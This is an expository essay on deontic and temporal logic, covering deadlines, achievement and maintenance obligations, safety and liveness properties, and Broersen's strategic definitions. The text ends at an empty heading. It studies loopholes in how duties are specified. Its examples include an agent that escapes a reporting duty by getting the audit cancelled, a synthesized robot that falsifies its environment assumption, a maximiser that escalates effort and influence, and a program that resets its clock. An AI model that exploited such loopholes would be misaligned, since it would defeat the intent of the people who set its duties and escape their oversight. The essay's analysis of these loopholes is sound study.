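# Deadlines, achievement and maintenance as limits on positive duties

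## Positive duties and three ways to limit them

A positive duty is a duty to do something or bring something about, such as helping a neighbour, while a negative duty is a duty to refrain from something, such as hurting a neighbour. Philosophers have long worried that positive duties have no natural stopping point, since an agent who has helped can nearly always help more. Deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and agent theory (the part of computer science that models how an agent decides what to do) have tools that bear on this worry, though they were developed mostly for other purposes. Both fields attach times to duties and separate duties to achieve a condition once from duties to keep it true.

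The same duty in three forms shows the difference:

- Help your neighbour.
- Help your neighbour by noon.
- Keep your neighbour safe until noon.

Each of these is an obligation, the logicians' word for a duty. Violation is the state of having failed an obligation that was in force. It is hard to say when violation of the bare "help your neighbour" would occur. Someone who has done nothing all day can still mean to help tomorrow, so some logicians hold that a duty of this form needs a deadline.

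A deadline is a time or event by which an achievement must have happened, or the duty is violated. "Help your neighbour by noon" is an achievement obligation with a deadline of noon. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives the usual definition of such an obligation, which is that the condition must occur at least once before the deadline. An agent who carries the neighbour's shopping upstairs at ten has met the duty and doesn't have to help again that morning.

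"Keep your neighbour safe until noon" allows no such rest because it is a maintenance obligation, which an agent meets only if the condition holds at every moment while the obligation is in force. If the neighbour is in danger at 11:59, the agent has failed, even if the previous two hours were safe. Noon also has a different role here, as the relief condition, which is the event that ends a maintenance obligation.

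Most real duties also have a trigger, the condition that brings them into force. The neighbour's phone call might be one. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a bank's customers must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. Opening the account is the trigger, the positive balance is the condition to maintain, and the end of the 30 days relieves the customer of the duty.

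Achievement and maintenance obligations correspond only partly to positive and negative duties, respectively. Governatori and colleagues observe that prohibitions form a large class of maintenance obligations, because "do not hurt your neighbour" requires the absence of hurt at every moment. But keeping a neighbour safe is also a maintenance obligation, even though it may take a whole morning of work.

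### Traces and temporal operators

Logicians make these definitions exact with temporal logic, which Arthur Prior introduced around 1960 as tense logic. The basic object is a trace, a sequence of states that represents one possible course of events. Each state specifies which statements are true at that moment. Traces in the literature are often infinite, but three states are enough to show how the operators work. The examples here use eleven o'clock, noon and one o'clock, with eleven o'clock as the present.

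F means "at some time". The formula F *help* is true if the neighbour gets help in at least one state from now on. It is true of a trace with no help at eleven or noon and help at one, although the help came an hour late, so F alone does not distinguish a punctual agent from a late one.

G means "at all times". G *safe* is true if the neighbour is safe in every state from now on. If the neighbour is safe at eleven but in danger at noon, G *safe* is false, even if the neighbour is safe again at one. Each of the two operators can be defined in terms of the other. Being safe at all times means never being in danger, so G *safe* is equivalent to "not F not *safe*".

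U means "until". *Safe* U *noon* is true if noon comes and the neighbour is safe in every state from now up to and including noon. Suppose the neighbour is safe at eleven and at noon but in danger at one. Then G *safe* is false, but *safe* U *noon* is true because it doesn't depend on what happens after noon. We can also use U to express the violation of "help by noon" as *not help* U *noon*, which means the neighbour goes without help right up to the deadline. This is true of the trace in which help came at one o'clock, so the late helper has violated the duty even though F *help* is true.

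Authors use slightly different conventions for F and G, and the differences can change whether a duty counts as fulfilled. The readings here follow *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, Broersen's 2006 paper on obligations with deadlines, in which F and G include the present state. Prior's versions cover only later instants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains. If an agent helps at eleven o'clock and never again, F *help* is false at eleven on Prior's reading, which is odd because the agent did the duty at once.

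A second problem is that the relief condition may never be met. Suppose the duty is to keep the neighbour safe until the doctor comes, and the doctor never comes. *Safe* U *doctor* is then false however well the agent behaves, since U requires its second condition to come true. Broersen also defines a "weak until", which is true if the neighbour stays safe until the doctor comes, or for ever if the doctor never does. The weak version is fairer to the agent, but the duty lasts for life if the doctor never comes.

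### How a duty turns into an optimization target

A formula such as F *help* is either true or false of a trace. Once help has happened, the formula is true whatever follows, so it gives an agent no reason to continue helping. Problems arise when the agent works from a score instead of the formula, which commonly happens in two ways.

The score may measure an amount. Help comes in degrees, so an agent can read "help your neighbour" as "give your neighbour as much help as possible". Each extra hour of help then raises the score.

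The score may instead measure a probability. Agents are rarely certain of what they have brought about, so they compare plans by how likely each is to make the formula true. Suppose an agent has left a bag of groceries at the neighbour's door and is 98 per cent sure that the neighbour has it. Ringing the bell would raise that probability, as would phoning afterwards or leaving a second bag in case someone stole the first. The duty requires only one delivery, and the agent may well have made it, but the agent can still make the outcome slightly more certain.

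In both cases the duty has become an open-ended optimization target. The agent treats "more" or "more surely" as always better, so it never has a reason to stop. This problem is worst for a maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score. A person usually stops because of tiredness, boredom or other plans, none of which is mentioned in the duty.

A related difficulty arises in philosophical debates about aid to people in need. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, describes the fear that duties to aid, once admitted, will become "relentlessly demanding" because it is hard to say where they end. Part of this fear comes from a contrast with negative duties, which look easy because a person can avoid killing, robbing and attacking anyone by staying at home. Lichtenberg thinks the contrast is overrated. Ordinary driving,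 heating and shopping now contribute to harm through the climate and supply chains, and trying to avoid every such contribution would be about as intrusive as any duty to give aid.

In the formal setting, too, the negative form of a duty does not limit the work it takes. An agent that wants to be ever surer of harming nobody can put in as much effort as one that wants to be ever surer of having helped. The difference is that doing nothing satisfies many negative duties but hardly any positive ones.

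### Limits in time, in content and in effort

Three separate limits could stop an agent from pursuing a positive duty for ever. A limit in time is a point after which the duty no longer binds. A limit in content is a level of result that counts as enough. A limit in effort is a cap on the resources or influence the agent uses to meet the duty.

A duty with a clear end and a clear result may not be modest. For example, you might have a duty to bring your neighbour one bag of groceries by noon, which lapses then because the neighbour leaves town. This duty is limited in time, and also in content, because a second bag would add nothing.

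Suppose a maximiser has this duty and scores its plans only by the chance that a bag arrives in time. It can hire couriers, each of whom independently fails to turn up one time in ten. With *n* couriers, the chance that at least one bag arrives is 1 − 0.1ⁿ, which is 0.9 for one courier, 0.99 for two and 0.999 for three. This chance rises with every courier but never reaches 1, so the agent always prefers to hire one more. It may also prefer to take other measures, such as persuading the police to close the street to traffic. These efforts stop at noon, because nothing done later can raise the chance. Until then, the agent's spending and influence are limited only by what it can obtain in a morning.

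A limit on effort has to be added separately. If the instruction adds "and spend no more than £20", and each courier costs £8, the agent can hire only two, which leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure. Whoever writes such a cap accepts some risk of violation in order to restrain the agent, which may be why the duties people care about are seldom worded with one.

The devices from deontic logic do not correspond exactly to the three limits. An achievement obligation sets a weak limit on content, since the condition need occur only once, and it lets the agent finish early. A maintenance obligation never lets the agent finish early, and it is limited in time only if it has a relief condition. Not every deadline sets a limit in time, since an unpaid bill is still owed the day after it was due. Neither device limits effort. For example, a duty to keep your neighbour safe until noon ends at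 noon, but an agent that cared only about the probability of safety might reasonably lock the neighbour in the cellar until then.

### From goals to obligations

The distinction between achievement and maintenance came into deontic logic from the study of goals. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out a logic of belief, goal, action and intention, meant as a specification for artificial agents. They had presented an earlier version at a conference as *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987). In their theory, an achievement goal is a goal for something to be true later that the agent believes is false now. They contrasted achievement goals with maintenance goals and stated conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Herzig and Longin, in *C&L intention revisited*, call this body of work "most influential" and refine its account of achievement goals.

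Programmers of software agents adopted the same vocabulary but used some terms differently. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an achievement goal must be true in the final state of a plan, while a "transient goal" need only be true at some point along the way. An achievement obligation in deontic logic requires only what a transient goal does. A robot obliged to visit the depot has met its duty once it has been there, but a robot with the textbook's achievement goal must end at the depot. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff found that the literature mostly dealt with achievement goals and only sometimes with maintenance goals, and they added further types written as temporal logic formulas.

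Broersen takes the terms "achievement" and "maintenance" from Cohen and Levesque's work on goals and applies them to duties about the future. An achievement obligation requires the agent to bring about something that is not already true, and a maintenance obligation requires it to preserve something that is. A year later, Governatori and colleagues based their own version on "similar ideas about intentions and goals". Their version drops the reference to what is true now and distinguishes the two obligations only by whether the condition must hold once or throughout.

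Broersen also shows that a maintenance duty can be expressed as an achievement duty with a deadline. Keeping the neighbour safe until noon becomes seeing to it that noon comes before the first moment of danger. The agent cannot make noon come sooner, so it must still work to prevent danger. This translation attaches the penalty to the first moment of danger, whereas under the rule that Governatori and colleagues use, every moment of danger before noon is a violation, so an agent that has already failed once still has a reason to pull the neighbour out.

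In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he does not. He does not go. Broersen treats the duty to help as an achievement obligation, "help before too late", where "too late" is a moment a fixed number of steps away. The duty not to tell becomes a maintenance obligation that lasts until that moment. Broersen concedes that Chisholm's sentence about helping mentions no such moment, but argues that it makes no sense as an achievement obligation without one.

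## Giving up smoking: a duty with no deadline

Broersen argues that achievement obligations need deadlines, starting with the example of a smoker who ought to stop. A logician might write this duty as O F *stop*, where O means "it is obligatory that" and F means "at some time". Broersen argues that this formula doesn't express an obligation at all, although it looks like a fair translation of "you ought to stop smoking".

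Deontic logicians assume that agents can violate norms, and they want to reason about what follows when an agent does, so most of them would agree that a supposed obligation nobody can violate isn't an obligation. The smoker's duty to stop seems impossible to violate if it has no deadline. If someone complains in March that the smoker hasn't stopped, the smoker can answer "I will later", and nothing that has happened by March proves the answer wrong. The same answer works in April and in forty years' time. So the duty needs a condition under which the smoker would be in violation, and a deadline supplies one. If the duty is to stop by New Year's Day, a smoker who is still smoking then has violated it.

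On a trace in which the smoker smokes every day for ever, F *stop* is false, so the smoker has in a sense violated the undated duty. But the violation doesn't happen on any particular day. Broersen is interested in agents that have to decide what to do next, and such a violation gives them no reason to stop today rather than tomorrow.

Real smokers die, so we could treat death as the deadline for every duty that has no other. This deadline isn't much use, because smokers don't know when they will die and can't respond to the violation once they have. A software agent that runs indefinitely doesn't have even this deadline.

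### The burnt library book

Broersen objects to the argument with the example of a borrower who has a duty to return a library book some day. If the borrower burns the book, it can never be returned, so "I will later" is false. The borrower seems to have violated an achievement obligation that had no deadline. In another of Broersen's examples, an agent with a duty to shake hands with the president some day violates it by cutting off its own hands.

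Broersen accepts these objections as valid but thinks deadlines are still crucial. The objections don't cover every case, because a smoker can't destroy the possibility of stopping. Also, if only an irrevocable act could violate the duty to return a library book, that duty would amount to a duty not to destroy the book, which is a contrived reading of "return the book".

Broersen then suggests a way to describe the difference between the two cases. A logician can stipulate that a duty to achieve something includes a duty to keep the achievement possible. The borrower violates this added duty at the moment the book burns. (A footnote considers a borrower who can reproduce exactly the same book, in which case the fire did not destroy the possibility after all.)

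As Broersen says, the stipulation doesn't help with the smoker, because it is hard to see what the smoker could do to make stopping impossible. Addiction is the best candidate, since each cigarette may make stopping a little harder. But people do stop after decades of heavy smoking, so a smoker can usually carry on without violating the added duty. The stipulation is of limited help even with the book, because a borrower who keeps it on a shelf in perfect condition for forty years has kept its return possible. In effect, the stipulation adds a maintenance obligation to the achievement obligation, and only the former is something the borrower can violate on a particular day.

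### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe this problem, which they developed for proving that programs behave as specified. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, build on a distinction that Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. Informally, a safety property says that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property says that some good thing eventually does. ("Safety" here has no special connection with danger.)

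In the formal version, a property is a set of infinite traces, namely the ones that satisfy it. The two definitions concern finite traces, meaning what an observer has seen so far:

- A property is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it begins with a finite trace that no continuation could put right.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

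An agent that violates a safety property therefore does so at an identifiable point. It is never too late to satisfy a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero on this point: "While there's life there's hope."

The short traces in the table show the difference. Each state is a day on which a person either smokes or stays smoke-free. "Open" means that some continuations satisfy the duty and others violate it.

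| Days so far | A smoke-free day at some time | Every day smoke-free | A smoke-free day within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoked | open | violated | open |
| smoked, smoked, smoked | open | violated | violated |
| smoked, smoke-free | fulfilled | violated | fulfilled |
| smoke-free, smoke-free, smoke-free | fulfilled | open | fulfilled |

The duty to have a smoke-free day at some time can still be fulfilled after any number of smoking days. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that software monitoring a running system likewise can report success or no verdict on an "eventually" property of this kind, but never failure. For a safety property such as "every day smoke-free", it can report failure or no verdict, but never success.

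Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which explains the library book case. Since a burnt book can't go back, the duty to return it combines a safety property, "don't burn the book before returning it", with a liveness property, "return the book at some time". A borrower who burns the book violates the safety property on a definite day, while one who leaves it on the shelf for ever violates only the liveness property, and not on any particular day. The smoker's duty contains no such safety property, because a smoke-free day can follow any number of smoking days.

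Undated requirements are still useful in verification, because a designer can examine a whole program instead of waiting to see what it does. Proofs of liveness use what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which typically involves a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall for ever. If a smoker on twenty cigarettes a day follows a plan to smoke one fewer each day, we can tell from the plan alone that a smoke-free day will come. Broersen accepts undated requirements of this sort. For example, a designer might require an agent to divide its thinking time fairly among its goals, and the design might fail to meet that requirement. But the agent can't usually choose its own design, so the requirement doesn't guide its decisions.

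### What a deadline changes

"A smoke-free day within three days" is a safety property, since three days of smoking refute it for good. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) discusses this effect in real-time systems. The claim that something good will happen eventually is a classic liveness property, but adding a time limit gives it many of the characteristics of safety, because time moves on by itself. If the clock could stop at 31 December, even a smoker with a New Year's Day deadline could say "later" for ever, so Henzinger defines safety and liveness relative to the progress of time.

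In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues consider how to treat an obligation whose deadline never comes. One option is that no such obligation can exist. Another is that it exists but is void, since no one ever evaluates compliance. A third is that the deadline is ill-defined but the agent must still comply at some point, however distant. This last option brings back the undated duty without making it any easier to violate, because under their formula the agent complies in every possible future, which leaves no future in which the agent fails.

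The logic doesn't determine how long a deadline should be. "Stop within a million years" is also a safety property, but it is no more useful to the smoker's family than "stop at some time".

To give up smoking is to reach a day after which there are no more cigarettes, so one smoke-free day isn't enough. In temporal logic this is F G *smoke-free*, or "at some time, always smoke-free". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses the same form for the task of swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. No finite trace refutes F G *smoke-free*, and none confirms it either, since a person who hasn't smoked for ten years may smoke tomorrow. A deadline of New Year's Day turns the duty into a maintenance obligation, triggered on that day, to be smoke-free every day from then on. The smoker violates it with the first cigarette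 of the year. The deadline sets only when the duty starts, so without a relief condition the duty lasts for the rest of the smoker's life.

Yang and colleagues also show that goals without deadlines are hard to learn. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, and prove that an algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour after finitely many trials only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has met the goal. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, one that can lead to the goal and one that can lead to a dead end. Each attempt at either action works with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing, so the agent can only guess which action is which until it has seen one work. The chance that it has seen one work after *N* attempts is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is at most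 about one in a thousand after a thousand attempts. For any number of attempts, *p* can be so small that the agent will probably still be guessing.

"Never reach the dead end" has the same problem, although it is a safety property. A deadline helps because it makes very slow processes unimportant. If the agent has only ten steps and *p* is one in a million, it will almost certainly miss the goal whichever action it picks, so a wrong guess makes very little difference.

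### Postponing for ever and never finishing

A duty with no deadline can fail in two opposite ways, depending on the agent's aim. Suppose an agent cares about its duty to quit smoking only enough to avoid violating it, and on any given day would rather smoke. Smoking today never violates the duty, so the agent puts off quitting for ever.

Even agents that want the result can postpone it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an endless series of agents, each of which can press a button or leave it to the next. Each agent reasons that it doesn't need to press the button because a later one will, so the button may never be pressed. One commenter describes this as an induction with no base case, and points out that the button would get pressed in a finite universe, where the series has to end. Another doubts that real agents could keep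 passing the task on forever.

A single agent can do much the same thing, however. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. It values today's play much more than future play, so its favourite plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day and puts off work each time, so it ends up playing every day, which is the outcome it ranks lowest. Many smokers will recognise this pattern from repeatedly deciding to have one last cigarette before quitting. The agent could carry out its favourite plan if it remembered that it had already had its day of play, but a rule based only on the present can't take that into account.

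The model of procrastination in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) quantifies this kind of preference. One agent counts immediate costs in full and later costs at half. It can incur a cost of 8 now and 8 later, or 2 now and 16 later. The second option has the higher total cost, 18 against 16, but the agent counts it as 10 and the first as 12, so it chooses the second. The paper gives deadlines as a standard example of how removing options can help an agent, since a deadline can help people finish a task they might otherwise never complete. But a deadline does not necessarily make people start early. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, model agents that share a costly task with a fixed time limit, and find that they tend to delay their part of the work.

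The evidence on how people respond to deadlines is mixed. For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2021), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people in New Zealand and offered to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute survey. A third had about a week to respond, a third had a month, and a third had no deadline. The response rate was highest with no deadline and lowest with a month, which the researchers suggest gave people permission to procrastinate. They contrast this with an experiment by Tversky and Shafir, who offered students $5 to complete a long questionnaire. The return rate was 60 per cent with a five-day deadline, 42 per cent with three weeks, and 25 per cent with no deadline. These were requests rather than duties, so they are only indirect evidence about the smoker. But they suggest that people often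 do tasks with no deadline promptly, even though they could always put them off.

An agent scored on its progress has the opposite problem, because it can keep making success slightly more likely, like the agent that left groceries at the neighbour's door. A smoker scored on the probability of never smoking again might move to an island with no tobacconist. A deadline for stopping doesn't prevent this, because the smoker can relapse at any time afterwards.

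### Promises without a date

People seem to have duties with no deadline that they can still breach. Suppose a father promises his young daughter that he will give up smoking, but doesn't say when. If he is still smoking when she turns forty, he has broken the promise, and saying that he will stop later is no defence. Yet it would be strange to pick out one cigarette as the one that broke it.

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum discusses this pattern in *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post about a book on instrumental rationality (the rationality of taking means to one's ends). In one example, someone baking a cake stops to listen to the radio. No single extra millisecond of listening will ruin the cake, but enough of them together will. Tenenbaum thinks there is no exact last moment when the baker can switch off the radio and still bake an acceptable cake. The baker can therefore act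 rationally at every moment and still be irrational over the whole afternoon. There is also no best moment to stop listening, so Tenenbaum concludes that an agent with ends like these cannot maximise and has to aim for enough of each.

If the same holds for duties, then Broersen moves too quickly from "there is no moment at which the smoker violates the duty" to "the smoker can't violate the duty". But the father's promise, unlike F *stop*, has a vague deadline, because there are times by which it is clearly too late. Smoking for thirty years breaks his promise as clearly as missing a New Year's Day deadline breaks a dated one, so the promise behaves like a safety property once enough time has passed. A weaker version of Broersen's conclusion still holds, that an achievement obligation needs some point by which an agent who hasn't fulfilled it has failed, though that point needn't be exact.

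A blurred deadline gives the agent less guidance, though. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, makes this objection to Tenenbaum with the example of someone who plans to read *War and Peace* over the summer holidays. Each time the reader considers reading, it is rational to go swimming instead, because there will be time to read later. Mayr asks how a principle that permits every swim can guide the reader at all. Tenenbaum also holds that someone who wastes the early days of writing a book by watching football, but later adopts a workable routine and finishes, was not irrational in those early days. Mayr objects that the writer couldn't have known this at the time, and that a principle can't guide people who find out only afterwards whether they complied with it. Tenenbaum might reply that the principle guides the whole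 pursuit and not each moment. But Mayr's objection is still serious for Broersen's agents, because they have to choose their next action.

Contract law also uses blurred deadlines. Where a contract for the sale of goods gives no delivery date, English and American law generally require the seller to deliver within a reasonable time. If the parties disagree, a court decides whether the seller took too long, considering factors such as the nature of the goods and the circumstances of the sale. This works well enough for a judge, who looks back on a delay that has already happened, but it is less help to a seller deciding whether to send the goods this week or next. The buyer can often make the deadline clearer by asking for delivery by a particular Friday, just as the daughter could ask her father to stop smoking before her next birthday.

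A duty can also rule out "later" without naming a date. *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1997) presents a logic, designed for software agents, that can express duties to act immediately or as soon as possible, as well as duties with deadlines. A smoker who must stop as soon as possible, and could stop today, has violated the duty if they haven't stopped by tonight. Such a duty leaves little freedom over when to act, which may be reasonable for a smoker but would be excessive for someone returning a library book.

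## Signalling before turning: a deadline the agent controls

Dutch traffic regulations require drivers to signal before they turn off a road. Broersen uses this rule to introduce a duty whose deadline is the turn itself, rather than a date or a vague stretch of time. The driver decides when to turn, or whether to turn at all.

Let ρ be what the agent must achieve (signalling) and δ the event that must not come first (turning). The duty is then O(ρ ≤ δ), or "it is obligatory that ρ happens no later than δ". The same formula covers "file the report before the audit" and, if δ is a clock time, "help your neighbour by noon".

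### The 2004 definition

Broersen first worked on this operator with Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer, in a paper of 2004. They used branching-time logic. A driver nearing a junction has several possible futures, and branching-time logic arranges their traces in a tree. The logic they chose, CTL (computation tree logic), can state that something happens in at least one possible future, with the operator E. Their definition amounts to this:

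O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬*viol*))

Here *viol* is true in states of violation, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, in every possible future where the driver turns without having signalled, the driver is in violation. If the driver could do so without violation in even one possible future, there would be no duty to signal.

The definition preserves some inferences that should hold. A driver who must signal before turning must also signal before turning left. If a driver must signal and look in the mirror at the same time before turning, then the driver must signal before turning. The definition also rightly blocks an inference that looks harmless. If a driver must signal before turning and must look over one shoulder before turning, it doesn't follow that the driver must do both at the same moment, because the driver can do one and then the other.

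The four authors found a serious difficulty, however. If the driver has already signalled, no future starting from now can satisfy "not signalling until the turn", so the formula is true. Having met ρ in time therefore implies having had a duty to meet it, whatever event δ is. Someone who knocks the indicator on while reaching for the wipers acquires a duty to signal before turning, and another to signal before lunch. These duties don't distort the agent's next decision, because they are already fulfilled. But a system that recorded fulfilled duties would list one for everything the agent happened to do.

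They blamed the difficulty on defining obligation only by the conditions for violating it, and suggested that adding conditions for success might remove the difficulty. Broersen took a different approach two years later.

### The strategic version

The 2006 version uses ATL (alternating-time temporal logic), in which several agents choose at the same time and their choices together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that fixes one agent's choice in every state. Broersen also replaces the general mark of violation with a named penalty, ξ. For the driver, ξ might be liability to a fine.

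The agent has the obligation if it has no strategy that is sure to reach δ without ρ and without the penalty. For a driver who isn't turning yet, the formula is:

O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) = ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩((¬ρ ∧ ¬δ) Uᵉ (δ ∧ ¬ρ ∧ ¬ξ))

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "agent A has a strategy to ensure that". Uᵉ is a version of "until" in which the first condition must hold before the final moment but need not hold at it. The bracketed part describes a drive with no signal and no turn, followed by a turn that is still unsignalled and carries no fine. The whole formula means that the driver cannot guarantee such a drive.

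A small state diagram shows how this works. A police officer may or may not be watching the junction.

| State | What is true there | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaching, no signal | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| 2 | signalling | 6 |
| 3 | unsignalled turn, officer watching, fine | nothing new |
| 4 | unsignalled turn, no officer, no fine | nothing new |
| 5 | straight on, no turn | nothing new |
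| 6 | turn after signalling, no fine | nothing new |

In state 1 the driver can signal, turn at once or go straight on. Signalling leads to state 2 and then to a lawful turn in state 6. Going straight on leads to state 5, where no turn happens. Turning at once leads to state 3 or state 4, depending on where the officer is, which the driver does not control. None of the three choices guarantees an unsignalled turn without a fine, so the driver has the duty.

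If we treat the fine as the violation, the 2004 definition gives the opposite answer. State 4 is a possible future in which the driver turns without signalling and isn't fined, so the driver would have no duty to signal. The strategic version handles inconsistent enforcement better, because under it a chance of escaping the fine doesn't cancel the duty.

A reliable way of escaping the penalty does remove the duty. Suppose the driver can see the officer, who always goes home at six. The driver can avoid the fine by waiting until six and then turning without signalling, so the duty disappears, even at five o'clock while the officer is still there. Broersen accepts this result in general terms: agents who have a strategy for skipping ρ without penalty do not have the obligation. Defining ξ as liability to a fine, rather than the fine itself, helps in this case, because a driver is liable whether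 or not anyone is watching. It doesn't help if the agent can remove the liability, as with an employee who can delete entries from the disciplinary file and would therefore have very few duties at work.

The definition also implies that the driver has no strategy that is sure to end the duty before signalling or turning. Other people might lift it, for example by changing the law, but the driver can't guarantee that.

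The strategic version has an odd result of its own when the agent can't be sure of reaching δ. If the engine may stall, no strategy guarantees that the driver turns at all, so none guarantees an unsignalled turn without a fine. The formula is then true whatever ρ is, so the driver has a duty to sing before turning as well as a duty to signal. Broersen calls this "rather counter intuitive".

### Can, and can avoid

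Broersen offers two amendments, each adding a condition about what the agent can do. The first is the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can". The agent has the amended obligation only if it has the original one and a strategy for reaching ρ while δ has not yet happened. If a car has no working indicator, and hand signals don't count, the driver still has a duty to signal before turning under the original definition, but not under the amended one.

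Philosophers mean different things by "can" in this principle. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) sets out eight versions, plus two more that give "can" a normative reading. One requires only that the obligatory thing be actually possible, while a stronger one requires that the agent be able to see to it. If a loose wire sometimes turns the indicator on when the car hits a bump, it is possible that the car will signal, but the driver can't see to it that it does, so only the weaker requirement is met. Broersen's amendment is of the stronger type, with a whole strategy in place of a single choice.

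The amendment suits Broersen's purpose, which is to keep agents from deliberating about things they can't do. But it causes a problem when the agent controls δ. The driver with the broken indicator can still avoid the fine by going straight on, and the unamended duty was a useful warning not to turn. The amended version removes that duty but keeps the fine for an unsignalled turn, so a software agent that consulted only its list of duties would turn and be fined.

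Broersen's second amendment is that "ought" implies "can avoid". The agent must have a strategy for reaching δ without ρ, whatever the penalty. Formally, the obligation O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) must hold while O(ρ ≤ δ : ⊥) does not, where ⊥ is a penalty that can never occur. If O(ρ ≤ δ : ⊥) were true, the agent would have no way to guarantee that it misses ρ. Broersen calls the amended obligation the "deliberate" version.

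This removes the difficulty from 2004. Once the driver has signalled, they can no longer reach the turn without having signalled, so the deliberate duty ends. A driver whose car signals automatically whenever the wheel turns likewise has no duty to signal. Trivial duties disappear too, such as the duty to make a tautology true before turning. Broersen thinks an artificial agent has no use for a duty that leaves it nothing to choose, although standard deontic logic contains an obligation to bring about tautologies and some logicians have defended it.

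The deliberate version also removes the duty to sing before turning in a car that may stall, but it wrongly removes the duty to signal too. A driver whose unreliable engine means they can't guarantee the turn can't guarantee an unsignalled turn either, so they would have no deliberate duty to signal.

Neither amendment helps if the penalty is already certain. A driver who will be liable to the same fine whatever happens has no strategy for avoiding it, so the original definition makes every action, even singing, a duty before turning. The duty to sing passes both tests because singing is possible and avoidable. Broersen explains that the original result arises because a penalty that is always true no longer separates good courses of action from bad ones.

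### Stopping the audit

Suppose a finance department must file a report before the audit. The duty has the same form as the driver's, O(*report* ≤ *audit* : *penalty*). The head of the department can comply by filing the report or by preventing the audit, perhaps by persuading the board to cancel it. Either way, no audit happens without a report, so the department never incurs the penalty.

Broersen points out that an agent can read O(ρ ≤ δ) either as a duty to do ρ before δ or as a duty to prevent δ until it has done ρ. On the second reading, a department that hasn't filed must block the audit until it files.

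The second reading is acceptable for the traffic rule, because the rule protects other road users from unannounced turns and a driver who goes straight on hasn't made one. The report is different, because the people who set the deadline wanted a report and presumably an audit as well. The formula doesn't distinguish the two cases. The duty to report also has no effective time limit, since it stays in force without falling due for as long as the department keeps the auditors away.

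Engineers have found the same loophole in programs that write other programs. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) study tools that build a controller from an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the system. The controller must make "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" true, which it can do by preventing the assumption from holding. Majumdar et al. write that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that do this.

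Their example is a robot in a maze with two rows of three cells, which it shares with a moving obstacle. The robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again. The designers assume that the obstacle will keep visiting the other two corners, so that it never blocks the middle for good. A sensible robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then crosses. A tool called slugs instead produced a robot that waits for the obstacle to reach the upper part of the maze, moves into the lower left corner and stays there for ever. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to visit its own two corners.

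### A deadline that is sure to arrive

Broersen solves this by reserving the name "deadline" for events the agent can't put off indefinitely. The general form O(ρ ≤ δ) is only a "temporal order obligation", a duty to do things in a certain order. It becomes a deadline obligation if we add that the agent has no strategy for G ¬δ (preventing δ for ever).

The remedy requires that the agent can't escape the audit. "The agent doesn't control the audit" is ambiguous, because it could also mean that the agent can't make the audit happen. That would be the wrong condition, because an agent that can't guarantee δ is in the position of the driver whose engine may stall, and has a duty to do everything before δ.

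The simplest way to meet this requirement is a timed deadline, D(δ, *n*), which is true when δ happens after exactly *n* steps, and at no other time, on every possible course of events. If D(*audit*, 3) is true, the audit comes on the third step whatever anyone does. A department that doesn't file will then face the audit without a report, and it can avoid the penalty only by filing. The timed deadline also fixes the deliberate version, since δ no longer depends on anything like an engine.

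But D(δ, *n*) only describes the situation, and adding it to a formula doesn't take any power away from the agent. If the head of department can get the audit cancelled, D(*audit*, 3) is false, so the department has no deadline obligation of this kind. Whoever writes the rule has to choose an event the agent can't control, which in practice is usually a date. "File by 1 March" applies whether or not the board cancels the audit. But the date isn't tied to the audit, so if the auditors arrive in February, a report filed on the last day of that month may be too late to help them.

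A date is outside the agent's control only if the agent can't alter the clock. A program that can reset the system clock may be able to stop time in the sense relevant to Henzinger's proviso about the progress of time. For such a program, the rule should refer to a clock that someone else keeps.

D(δ, *n*) lets δ happen only once, so it suits a single audit better than monthly rent. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, report that an earlier deadline logic in the same family couldn't handle rent because its violation markers were not specific enough. They attach a time to each violation so that the same agent can break the same norm twice.

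### Two other remedies

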